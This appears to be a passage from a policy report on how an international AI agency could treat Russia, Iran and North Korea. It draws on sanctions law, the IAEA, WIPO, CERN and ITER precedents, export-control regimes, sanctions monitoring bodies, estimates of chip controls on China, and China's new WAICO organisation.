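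Since December 2017 another resolution has banned exports to North Korea of whole categories of machinery and electronics, including computers, servers and chips, unless the committee makes an exception. However, the UN's controls on weapons-related technology exempt information in the public domain, according to a paper by the World Intellectual Property Organization. The agency might therefore be able to pass on published safety research, but North Korea can read that without joining.

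The UN resolutions on Iran ban goods and help that could contribute to uranium enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work or missiles. They do not ban AI assistance in general, but a general-purpose model is hard to classify because it can help a doctor or a missile engineer.

An agency unsure what it may give Iran would normally ask the Security Council's Iran sanctions committee, but that committee has no chair and barely functions, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions are back in force because, they argue, the European governments skipped steps in the 2015 deal's dispute procedure before triggering snapback, according to Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026). In June 2026, Russia and China objected even to holding a Council meeting on the committee but lost the vote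 11 to 2, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions on Iran as restored, and so does the IAEA's Board, whose November 2025 resolution lists the old Security Council resolutions as applying again (IAEA, 2025). An AI agency would also have to decide whether the sanctions apply, and Russia and China, if they were members, would probably contest any refusal to help Iran. By October the United States was seeking a new UN body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026). Monitors could report violations, but an agency would still need someone with the authority to approve projects in advance.

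### Suppliers and banks under national law

US export controls still apply to a product after it leaves the United States, and they cover some products made abroad. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan needs an American licence to enter Iran, whoever sends it. A machine built elsewhere can also need one if more than 10 per cent of its value is controlled American content. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a prosecutor could do little to the agency. Its suppliers, shippers and banks don't have that immunity and would refuse an unlicensed order.

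Some sanctions also cover services. In October 2025 the EU adopted a ban on supplying AI services and high-performance computing to the Russian government and to companies in Russia. Keeping the chips in Europe and letting Russians use them remotely would therefore not avoid the sanctions.

| | UN sanctions | US and EU sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | No computers without the committee's approval; most scientific cooperation suspended | Near-total bans on trade |
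| Iran | No help with enrichment or missiles; other AI assistance allowed | The US bans most goods and services; EU bans are narrower |
| Russia | None | Both ban advanced chips; the EU also bans AI services |

Banks can even stop a member from paying the agency. In January 2021 Iran lost its vote in the UN General Assembly over unpaid dues. It had about $7 billion from oil sales in South Korean banks, but the banks would not release the money for fear of US penalties. That June the US allowed about $16 million of it to go to the UN, and Iran got its vote back. Iran lost the vote again in January 2022 and regained it within weeks, after South Korea transferred about $18 million from the same funds, again with US permission.

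The UN Charter lets the General Assembly allow a member in arrears to vote if it cannot pay for reasons beyond its control, but this takes a political decision. An AI agency could instead treat dues as paid once a member had put them into a supervised account, even if a bank then refused to forward them. Otherwise, the agency's rule on arrears would give the US Treasury influence over whether Iran could vote.

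### How the IAEA cut its help to Iran

The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology in hospitals, farming and power generation. Its Board can refuse a project even when no UN sanctions are in place. In November 2006, it set aside Iran's request for help with the heavy-water reactor at Arak. A month later the Security Council limited the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, plus some work on light-water reactors such as Bushehr.

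IAEA staff then sorted all 55 projects that were open to Iran:

| | Iran's own projects | Regional | Interregional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 11 | 20 | 2 | 33 |
| Check each activity | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Stop | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Work on cancer drugs, tests for foot-and-mouth disease, a study of Tehran's groundwater and advice on starting up the Bushehr reactor safely could continue. The three Iranian projects that stopped were planning for future nuclear power stations, a new nuclear technology centre and the use of radiation to toughen cables. The staff stopped the cable project because it was industrial, and they did not have to show that it would help build a weapon. They also stopped regional courses on project management because these fitted none of the permitted purposes.

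The IAEA Board approved the cuts to Iran's aid on 8 March 2007, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007). UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007) reports that the cuts suspended 22 projects, 12 of them only in part. Only North Korea and Iraq had faced such a penalty before, according to Jahn's *UN Nuclear Agency Suspends Iran Aid* (2007).

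Iran said the cuts would not affect enrichment, and it kept enriching uranium. North Korea left the agency three days after the Board cut off its non-medical help in 1994, but the two were already in a much larger dispute over North Korea's fuel rods, so the cut probably did not cause its departure. Neither case suggests that withdrawing modest assistance changes a government's mind about a weapons programme.

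Most AI benefits would fall into the middle row of the table. A laboratory that tests cattle for disease can do little else, but a course in machine learning or a block of computing time has many uses. The agency would need enough staff to check each activity, and after a project ended it could not control what the trainees did with their skills.

### The computers that WIPO sent to North Korea and Iran

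WIPO, the UN agency for patents and copyright, began giving computers to the North Korean and Iranian patent offices in about 2000, as part of a programme for developing countries. Fox News exposed the shipments in spring 2012. The equipment for North Korea included a Hewlett-Packard server, a $14,000 printer, 24 terabytes of storage and a SonicWall firewall, according to the trade newsletter WTTL (2016). In *U.S. Should Hold WIPO Accountable and Dissuade Future Violations of U.N. Sanctions*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, counted 48 WIPO assistance programmes for Iran and 16 for North Korea, though these covered more than computers.

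Most WIPO members apparently had not known about the shipments. WIPO's reports on its technical assistance never specifically mentioned them, and before May 2012 WIPO had no procedure for checking such projects against sanctions.

In September 2012 the Security Council's North Korea committee found that WIPO's shipments to the country had not violated UN sanctions, though it suggested that WIPO should have consulted it first, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Sanctions Committee Finds No Violation In WIPO Shipments To North Korea* (2012). The Iran committee also found nothing that prohibited WIPO's assistance to Iran. But WIPO (2012) quotes the committee's letter as referring to a "proposed project as described in your letter", so the committee was relying on WIPO's own description.

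WIPO had also commissioned an outside review from Stig Edqvist, a Swedish detective, and John Barker, an American export-control lawyer. They left the question of UN sanctions to the committees but wrote that they "simply cannot fathom" why WIPO had expected its members to approve. North Korea and Iran could not legally have bought most of the American equipment themselves. The firewall alone was subject to national security, anti-terrorism and encryption controls, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Review Of WIPO Shipments To Iran, North Korea Issued*.

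WIPO replied that national laws do not bind an international organisation. Fox News' *U.N. shipment of high-tech to North Korea, Iran unjustified and unfathomable* says that WIPO clearly broke US export law, but this is the outlet's reading of the review. The question was still open at a congressional hearing in 2016. The reviewers answered WIPO's claim of immunity by writing that other international organisations have the same immunity but often respect national export laws anyway (quoted in The Daily Signal).

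WIPO was advised to appoint a compliance officer, make contractors obtain export licences, check who uses the equipment, and have it returned or destroyed when the work ends. It had already gone further in July 2012, when it stopped supplying any computer hardware in its assistance programmes, according to IPWatchdog's *WIPO Responds on Sending Computers to North Korea, Iran* (2012). It also promised to submit its yearly plans for sanctioned countries to the UN sanctions committees. An AI agency could do the same with its plans for North Korea, but it would get no answer on Iran while the Iran committee has no chair.

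### Why CERN dropped Russia and ITER kept it

Russia was an observer at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, but never a member, and worked there under a cooperation agreement. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). The cooperation agreement ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023 the CERN Council decided to let it expire, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023).

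CERN could replace Russia's contribution. Russia paid about 4.5 per cent of the yearly running costs of the experiments at CERN's main accelerator, or 2.3 million Swiss francs, and had promised 40 million francs towards an upgrade. According to Dawn (2024), other countries took over the yearly share, CERN covered the rest, and no delay was expected. Russian scientists employed by institutes outside Russia can still work with CERN.

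ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which signed its founding treaty in 2006. The treaty lets any member except the EU, which hosts the reactor, withdraw after ten years, but it has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia is still a member in 2026.

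The members also supply most of ITER as finished parts rather than cash. Russia built one of the reactor's ring-shaped magnets, nine metres across, in St Petersburg and shipped it to France in November 2022, during the war in Ukraine. It is also responsible for special cables, microwave generators and part of the reactor's inner wall. Replacing Russia would have meant finding new factories for parts that few companies can make, on a project already years late. The EU instead exempted cooperation under the ITER treaty from some of its sanctions on Russia.

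The legal form of the cooperation made it easy for CERN to end it, but did not force CERN to do so. CERN had a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation based in Dubna, near Moscow. The CERN Council kept that agreement, though the restrictions of March 2022 remain in place, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. Some governments evidently saw an institute with several member states differently from one run by Russia alone.

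Expiry dates would be useful for an AI agency's benefits but dangerous for its inspections. If one agreement covered both, the members could stop sending technology to Russia only by giving up their access to Russia's data centres. Two agreements would avoid this, one setting permanent inspection duties and the other a five-year programme of benefits. The agency should also avoid depending on a hostile member for anything it cannot replace, such as a data centre or monitoring equipment.

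### Access through the agency's own servers

The agency could keep its chips and models and let members use them over the internet. It could log requests, refuse dangerous ones and close an account within minutes, none of which it could do with chips it had given away. But it would need to put the servers in a country whose law allowed the service, and American suppliers might still need licences. The UN rules on cooperation with North Korea would probably apply to remote access too.

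A sanctioned government would gain less than it first appears, because it can already download open-weight models that are some months behind the best ones, and it would not send military or police work through a computer that foreigners monitor. For civilian work, computing time might be more useful than access to a model. An allocation of 1,000 H100-equivalents would give Russian researchers about twice the capacity that Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer had before the October strikes.

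Iran would probably be wary of a service that its adversaries could switch off, since it designed its national AI platform to survive sanctions and internet cuts. North Koreans already use foreign models under false identities. An official account would subject their government to supervision and give it little in return, unless the agency's models were much better than those North Korea could get elsewhere.

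### Rewards after verified compliance

Under a second design, the agency would release chips or computing time only after inspectors confirmed that a member was meeting its obligations. Giving inspectors access would be a better test of compliance than observing a ban on the largest training runs, because none of the three states could break such a ban today.

The member would have to comply first and trust the others to deliver later. Suppose that compliance costs a government 4 points a year over a ten-year agreement, and that the promised benefit is worth 10 points a year once it starts. If the benefit fails to arrive on time, the government leaves. With a delay of *d* years and a probability *q* that the others deliver, joining pays if

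*q* × (10 × (10 − *d*) − 40) > (1 − *q*) × 4*d*

The government needs to believe that the chance of delivery is above 17 per cent if the delay is two years, and above 67 per cent if it is five. Iran would think the chance was low after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. Small, early instalments would help, and would also limit the loss if a member took the chips and left.

The agency could not promise American chips on its own, because the US government would have to license them and, for North Korea, the UN sanctions committee would also have to approve them. Russia has the most to gain, since it is very short of chips and has data centres that could use them. But the United States and the EU are unlikely to supply them while Russia is fighting in Ukraine, because the chips could end up in military use. Iran's leaders want wider relief from sanctions, which an AI agency cannot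 grant.

### Duties without technology

Under the third design, which is the easiest to reconcile with sanctions, the state accepts inspections and gets a vote but no chips, training or computing time. Russia has stayed in the OPCW even though it receives little technology there and keeps losing elections for a seat on the Executive Council, which suggests that a government may value such a membership. In an AI agency, Russia would gain a say in rules that affect its companies and a way to raise questions about American data centres.

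North Korea has never joined the OPCW, although membership would give it a vote and easier trade in chemicals. A vote in an AI agency would probably not persuade it to admit inspectors either.

For Iran, the most valuable benefit might be a promise by other members not to attack declared data centres, like the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Iran would have reason to doubt the promise, but no sanctions law forbids making it, and the agency would not have to ship anything.

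## How have groups of states put pressure on countries outside their agreements?

If a government refuses every offer of membership, the members can still restrict the goods, money and ships that reach it from their territory. A regime against outsiders is an arrangement that places such restrictions on countries that are outside a group or don't meet its conditions. Unlike inspections, it does not need the target's consent.

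### Withholding technology

In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies agreed to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. They set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had a small office in Paris and no founding treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union needed a licence from its own government, and for the most sensitive items every other member had to agree too.

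Computing offers some of the better evidence that CoCom worked. Soviet buyers could not get the leading Western machines, and in the late 1960s their government decided to copy IBM's System/360. The first copies appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. CoCom was only one cause of this lag. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable components, and the decision to copy kept Soviet engineers behind, since they could copy only what IBM had already sold.

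The best-known leak began in 1982, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sent the Soviet Union machine tools that could mill quieter submarine propellers. The company had told the Japanese government that they were a simpler model. CoCom had no inspectors and learned of the sale only in 1985, from an employee of a trading company involved in it. Members also disagreed about what to withhold. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the United States gave up within months. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia.

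The Nuclear Suppliers Group lets its members sell nuclear technology, but only on certain conditions. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on export rules. They included the Soviet Union and France, which did not join the NPT until 1992, because common rules would have achieved little without two of the main sellers. The group now has 48 members. Since 1992 they have agreed to sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

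The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a mixed record. In 1978, under American pressure, France abandoned a contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, which closed off one route to a bomb. Pakistan instead enriched uranium with centrifuges, buying many of the parts from European companies and often choosing items just outside the control lists. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept full safeguards, although India had never joined the NPT. Countries that had accepted full safeguards then had reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

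### Bans on trade with non-parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the chemicals it lists into three schedules. Members may trade Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, only with each other and only for a few permitted purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, and the convention has banned members from trading these with non-members since April 2000. Non-members can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, if their governments certify that the chemicals will not go into weapons.

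This rule seems to have helped bring in the United States. American chemical companies feared losing up to $600 million a year in sales and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have stayed out, and North Korea had little legal chemical trade with the members to lose.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, stopped importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party was exempt from the bans if it showed that it followed the protocol's limits. By 2009 every UN member had joined, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

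The economist Scott Barrett credits trade restrictions with much of the Montreal Protocol's success, since each new party made staying out more expensive for the rest. But in 1990 the parties also created a fund to help poorer countries stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, and China and India joined only after that. North Korea joined in 1995 and received money from the fund. Because countries faced trade restrictions and were also offered payments, the protocol's success does not show that the restrictions alone would have been enough.

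An AI treaty could threaten to cut non-parties off from advanced chips, but Russia, Iran and North Korea already cannot legally buy American ones. The threat would have little effect on them unless the members also promised to sell to countries that joined. It would affect a country such as Kazakhstan or Malaysia more, since it can buy the chips and might pass them on.

### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the leading industrial countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It has no power to punish anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses and a shorter blacklist of those it considers most dangerous. For the worst cases, it calls on governments to take countermeasures, such as limiting transactions with the country or refusing to let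 its banks open branches. Banks elsewhere then find business with the country too risky or too expensive to check.

FATF first called for countermeasures against Iran in 2009 and against North Korea in 2011. It suspended those against Iran in 2016, after Iran promised reforms, and fully restored them in February 2020 because Iran had not ratified two UN conventions. Most large European banks avoided Iran even during the suspension because they feared American penalties, so it is hard to tell how much difference the blacklist alone made.

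The evidence is better for grey-listing. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Pakistan prosecuted several militant leaders while it was on the list from 2018 to 2022. But Pakistan needed foreign loans, and a government already cut off from foreign banks has less reason to respond.

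Russia belonged to FATF when it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 the other members suspended its membership, the first suspension in FATF's history, but said it still had to meet the standards. Ukraine has pressed for Russia to go on the blacklist as well. FATF decides by consensus, and members that trade heavily with Russia, such as China and India, have good reason to refuse.

A single government can sometimes put more pressure on a country by threatening one bank than a group of states can. In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. The bank's North Korean accounts, worth about $25 million, were frozen, and other banks dropped North Korean customers to protect their own access to dollars. North Korea refused to return to nuclear talks, tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006 and got the money back the next year. The measure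 hurt North Korea, but it made no concession until the United States was willing to reverse the measure.

### Intercepting cargo

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen had bought them, no law forbade the delivery, and the United States let the ship go. Five months later President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose participants promise to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related goods. More than 100 countries have endorsed it, including Russia but not China.

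The Proliferation Security Initiative created no new right to board ships. Participants act under their own laws in their own ports and waters, and on the high seas they normally need permission from the country where the ship is registered. The United States has agreements with several of the largest registries, including Panama and Liberia, to speed up such requests.

Supporters of the Proliferation Security Initiative often cite the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In October 2003 American and British intelligence identified the cargo, the owner agreed to divert the ship to Italy, and inspectors found the parts. Libya announced that December that it was giving up its nuclear programme. But it had already been negotiating in secret for months, and officials have disagreed about whether the operation was part of the initiative.

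To intercept an AI server, customs officers would need a tip from the manufacturer or an informant about which shipment to open, because a server fits on one pallet and can travel by air among thousands of ordinary computers. They could not stop someone from downloading a model.

### The UN panel on North Korea

North Korea has faced nearly all these instruments at once. The Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions against it between October 2006 and December 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the Council created a panel in 2009 to investigate violations, and the UN Secretary-General appointed its eight experts. Each of the Council's five permanent members always had an expert on the panel, as did Japan and South Korea.

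The panel published 20 reports, the last of them 615 pages long. According to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024), most states accepted the reports as impartial, and customs services and companies used them to tighten their own checks. The panel also pointed out where sanctions obstructed humanitarian aid. Its Russian and Chinese experts often disputed their colleagues' evidence, and in 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report.

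Russia and China could also keep violations by their companies out of the public reports, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). But the article also says that findings that had survived Russian and Chinese objections were harder for others to dismiss.

Russia voted to renew the panel in March 2022 and March 2023. Later that year it began importing North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of resolutions it had voted for, and the panel started investigating. When the mandate came up for renewal in 2024, Russia proposed that the sanctions themselves expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. Russia could then have ended them with a single veto, and the United States refused. To win China's support, the Americans, Japanese and South Koreans offered to keep the panel's midterm report confidential.

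On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that helped the UN Security Council monitor sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, Russia's representative argued that the sanctions had no end date, had failed to achieve their aims and burdened ordinary North Koreans, and that the panel spread biased information. The American representative replied that Russia wanted to silence a panel that had begun reporting on Russia. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

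China shared some of Russia's complaints about the sanctions, and those complaints had some basis. But the veto addressed none of them, because it ended the reporting and left the sanctions in place. In the weeks before the panel closed on 30 April, three of its experts went to Ukraine, examined a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January, and identified it as North Korean.

### The team that eleven states set up

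Governments considered three replacements for the UN's panel of experts on North Korea. The Council's sanctions committee could have gathered evidence itself, but it works by consensus, so Russia could have stopped it from even inviting a speaker. The General Assembly could have created a new panel without a veto, but Japan and South Korea doubted that enough countries would vote for one. The third option was to work outside the UN. 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024), by a former coordinator of the panel, argues that this could be better, because political deadlock and timid officials had held the panel back.

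In October 2024 eleven states formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT): Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. It has published three reports.

Russian ships carried up to 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024, and North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles, according to MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). Russia supplied air-defence equipment, oil far above the UN limit, and battlefield data that made North Korean missiles more accurate. Many of these claims rest on information from one unnamed member state. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, had estimated only 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds of the two main calibres over a longer period. By March 2026 it had raised its estimate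 to between 8 and 11 million since mid-2023, which is easier to reconcile with MSMT's figure.

The second report covered hacking and IT workers. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The theft from the exchange Bybit accounted for $1.4 billion of the 2025 figure. At least 15 Chinese banks handled money from the thefts or from IT work. The US government later put the total for 2025 above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) credits the team with connecting scattered evidence and showing how IT workers fit into organisations already under UN sanctions.

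The third, from September 2026, is about North Korean labourers abroad, whom UN members should have sent home by the end of 2019. Between 35,600 and 101,280 still work in at least 17 countries, and they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). Most are in China. Some of those in Russia build military drones at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. Russia disguises many workers by giving them student visas.

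### Working without a UN mandate

The team can publish findings about Russia and China that the UN panel could not. 38 North warned in 2025 that members might hold back to protect their trade with China or talks with Russia. The team's passages on Chinese banks and Russian drone factories suggest that members have not held back much, though outsiders cannot see what they left out.

The MSMT has no authority over anyone outside it. It cannot add a company to the UN's sanctions list, because Russia or China would block that in the committee, so each member can only use its own national sanctions. Other countries have no duty to answer its questions. Before publishing its third report, the MSMT contacted 35 governments about North Koreans on their territory, and it printed only the replies that contained new information or described action taken. 38 North expected multinational companies to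 take more notice than neutral governments, because companies fear losing access to Western banks.

The membership of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which monitors sanctions on North Korea, also makes it easy to criticise. In RUSI's *New body to monitor North Korea sanctions enforcement faces doubts about legitimacy* (2024), a former member of the UN panel predicted that the team would lack credibility with many states, especially those it was most likely to expose. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), from an organisation that follows the Council, notes that some Council members still give the team less weight than a UN body. The forecast suggests admitting more countries and explaining how the team works. North Korea called the team a "ghost group", according to *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (Hou,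 2026).

The team's findings lead to some action. In October 2026 its members and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean hacking and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the worst violations are hard to punish in this way. The Lowy Institute notes that when a government organises the trade itself, its own police will not prosecute. The institute sees the team as a possible model for other deadlocked sanctions. Iran is the obvious candidate, because Russia and China blocked the UN panel on Iran in September 2026.

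It is harder to show that North Korea's banned trade grew because the UN panel closed. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a South Korean rights group counted 3,756 sightings of large ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019. But the count includes ships with legal cargo, and 2019 was five years before the veto, so some of the rise may have come before it. The group's figures for ships under sanctions are more telling. These ships made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019. South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea exported 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025, despite a total UN ban.

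### Chip controls on China

American export controls on AI chips are today's version of CoCom, with China as the main target. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 to stay just below the limits. They calculated about as fast as the banned models but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. China bought nearly 240,000 of them in the year before the United States tightened the rule in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the computing speed of its H200, and sold about 1.5 million of them to China.

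ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the results by source:

| Source of China's compute | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
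| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows total about 1.8 million, close to the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's shares imply for chips inside China. The rest is rented abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal until November 2026.

Smuggling grew as the controls tightened. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips amounting to 159,000 H100-equivalents reached China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. CNAS (2025) had estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, or some 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through a front company. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all diversion has been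 discovered, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

Renting chips weakened the controls more than smuggling did, although it is harder to call a leak because the rules allowed it. It seems that China can use the rented chips for large training runs, because the customer's distance does not slow communication between chips in the same building. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using banned Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably for training, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

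A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has missed the November date for its next flagship model and may not release it until 2027. But one of the newspaper's anonymous sources blames part of that delay on American companies' defences against distillation, which are not export controls.

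Z.AI has also adapted. In November it released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

### How much time do the controls buy?

A rough calculation shows why a large shortage of chips can produce a fairly short delay. Suppose, as before, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, and that both countries' compute grows 3.3 times a year. The abilities within a country's reach then advance as if its compute were growing 3 × 3.3 = 9.9 times a year. A country with 1/*k* of its rival's compute reaches each ability later by

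delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln 9.9

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which delays China by about ten months. Halving China's compute would add less than four months to that delay. Removing all the rented capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate would add a little over two months, although a company that relies on rented chips, as Moonshot seems to, would suffer much more.

Controls cause a longer delay if they also slow the growth of China's compute. If China's compute only doubled each year while America's continued to grow 3.3 times, the delay would start at 13 months and reach 23 months for models that the United States trains three years from now. There is some sign of slower growth in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch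 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

The formula leaves out distillation and published research, which both shorten the delay. It also treats a country's chips as one pool, although the size of the biggest training run depends on how companies divide them. Finally, it measures only the delay in reaching a given ability, and leaves out the lasting disadvantage that a country with few chips can run fewer copies of a model once it has one.

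### What pressure from outside cannot do

All these measures need the main suppliers to take part. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018, while China was enforcing new UN bans. The bans hurt far less once China and Russia relaxed enforcement. Chip controls have worked on Russia and Iran because Nvidia designs most of the best chips and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. If Huawei ever had chips to spare, China alone could decide whether Russia got them.

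They also reveal less than inspections do. Before it lost access, the IAEA knew Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. MSMT's highest estimate of the number of North Korean workers abroad is almost three times its lowest, and ChinaTalk's range for Chinese compute is about as wide. Neither method can show how the workers' earnings or the chips are used. ChinaTalk proposes that cloud companies identify their customers to the US government, which would narrow the range for rented chips but not for smuggled ones.

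Pressure can also push the targeted countries to cooperate with each other. Russia needed shells, North Korea needed oil and military technology, and each had little left to lose from breaking the sanctions on the other. They signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and in April 2026 their officials were negotiating military cooperation up to 2031, according to Security Council Report. Such partnerships matter less in AI for now, because Russia has few chips to share. The larger effect is on China, where export controls on chips give customers a reason to buy from Huawei and other local producers, even when Nvidia's chips are better. As those producers improve, withholding foreign chips puts less pressure on China.

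The most serious objection is that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the pressure. In April 2026 the IAEA's Rafael Grossi put its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and said the country had probably built another enrichment plant. North Korea also tested more than 100 ballistic missiles between January 2021 and spring 2024.

Supporters of sanctions reply that they made the programme more expensive and delayed it. Green and colleagues report that South Korean officials believe the measures slowed North Korea down while South Korea built up its defences. These officials had always favoured sanctions, and nobody can observe what North Korea would have done without them. But the timing of the sanctions supports the case for them. The first UN sanctions came after the first nuclear test, and the Council did not ban most North Korean exports until 2016 and 2017, by which time the country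 had tested several bombs. The strictest measures came too late to prevent the first weapon, so their failure to remove the arsenal is weak evidence of what they might have done 20 years earlier.

Chip controls, by contrast, started before Russia, Iran or North Korea could train a frontier model. By the calculation above, they delay a country with as many chips as China by about a year. The delay helps only if other governments use it, for instance to secure power grids and hospitals against the attacks that better models will make easier.

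## How do existing AI bodies and draft AI treaties treat these states?

No AI organisation sends inspectors into its members' data centres today, so a hostile state gives up little by joining one. Russia and Iran have signed the founding treaty of a new Chinese-led organisation, and the UN's main AI meeting is open to all three states. The United States and its allies have formed smaller groups without them. Researchers have drafted treaties that would require far more of the three governments, including one that would allow military strikes to stop a country from building superintelligence.

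### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Vladimir Putin's office, signed for Russia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Iran's ambassador to China signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Seven other countries, including Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 or 31 July.

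North Korea's position is unclear. The Chinese ministry's announcement names only a few of the 29 countries, and North Korea is not one of them. It is also not among the eight that signed at the end of July.

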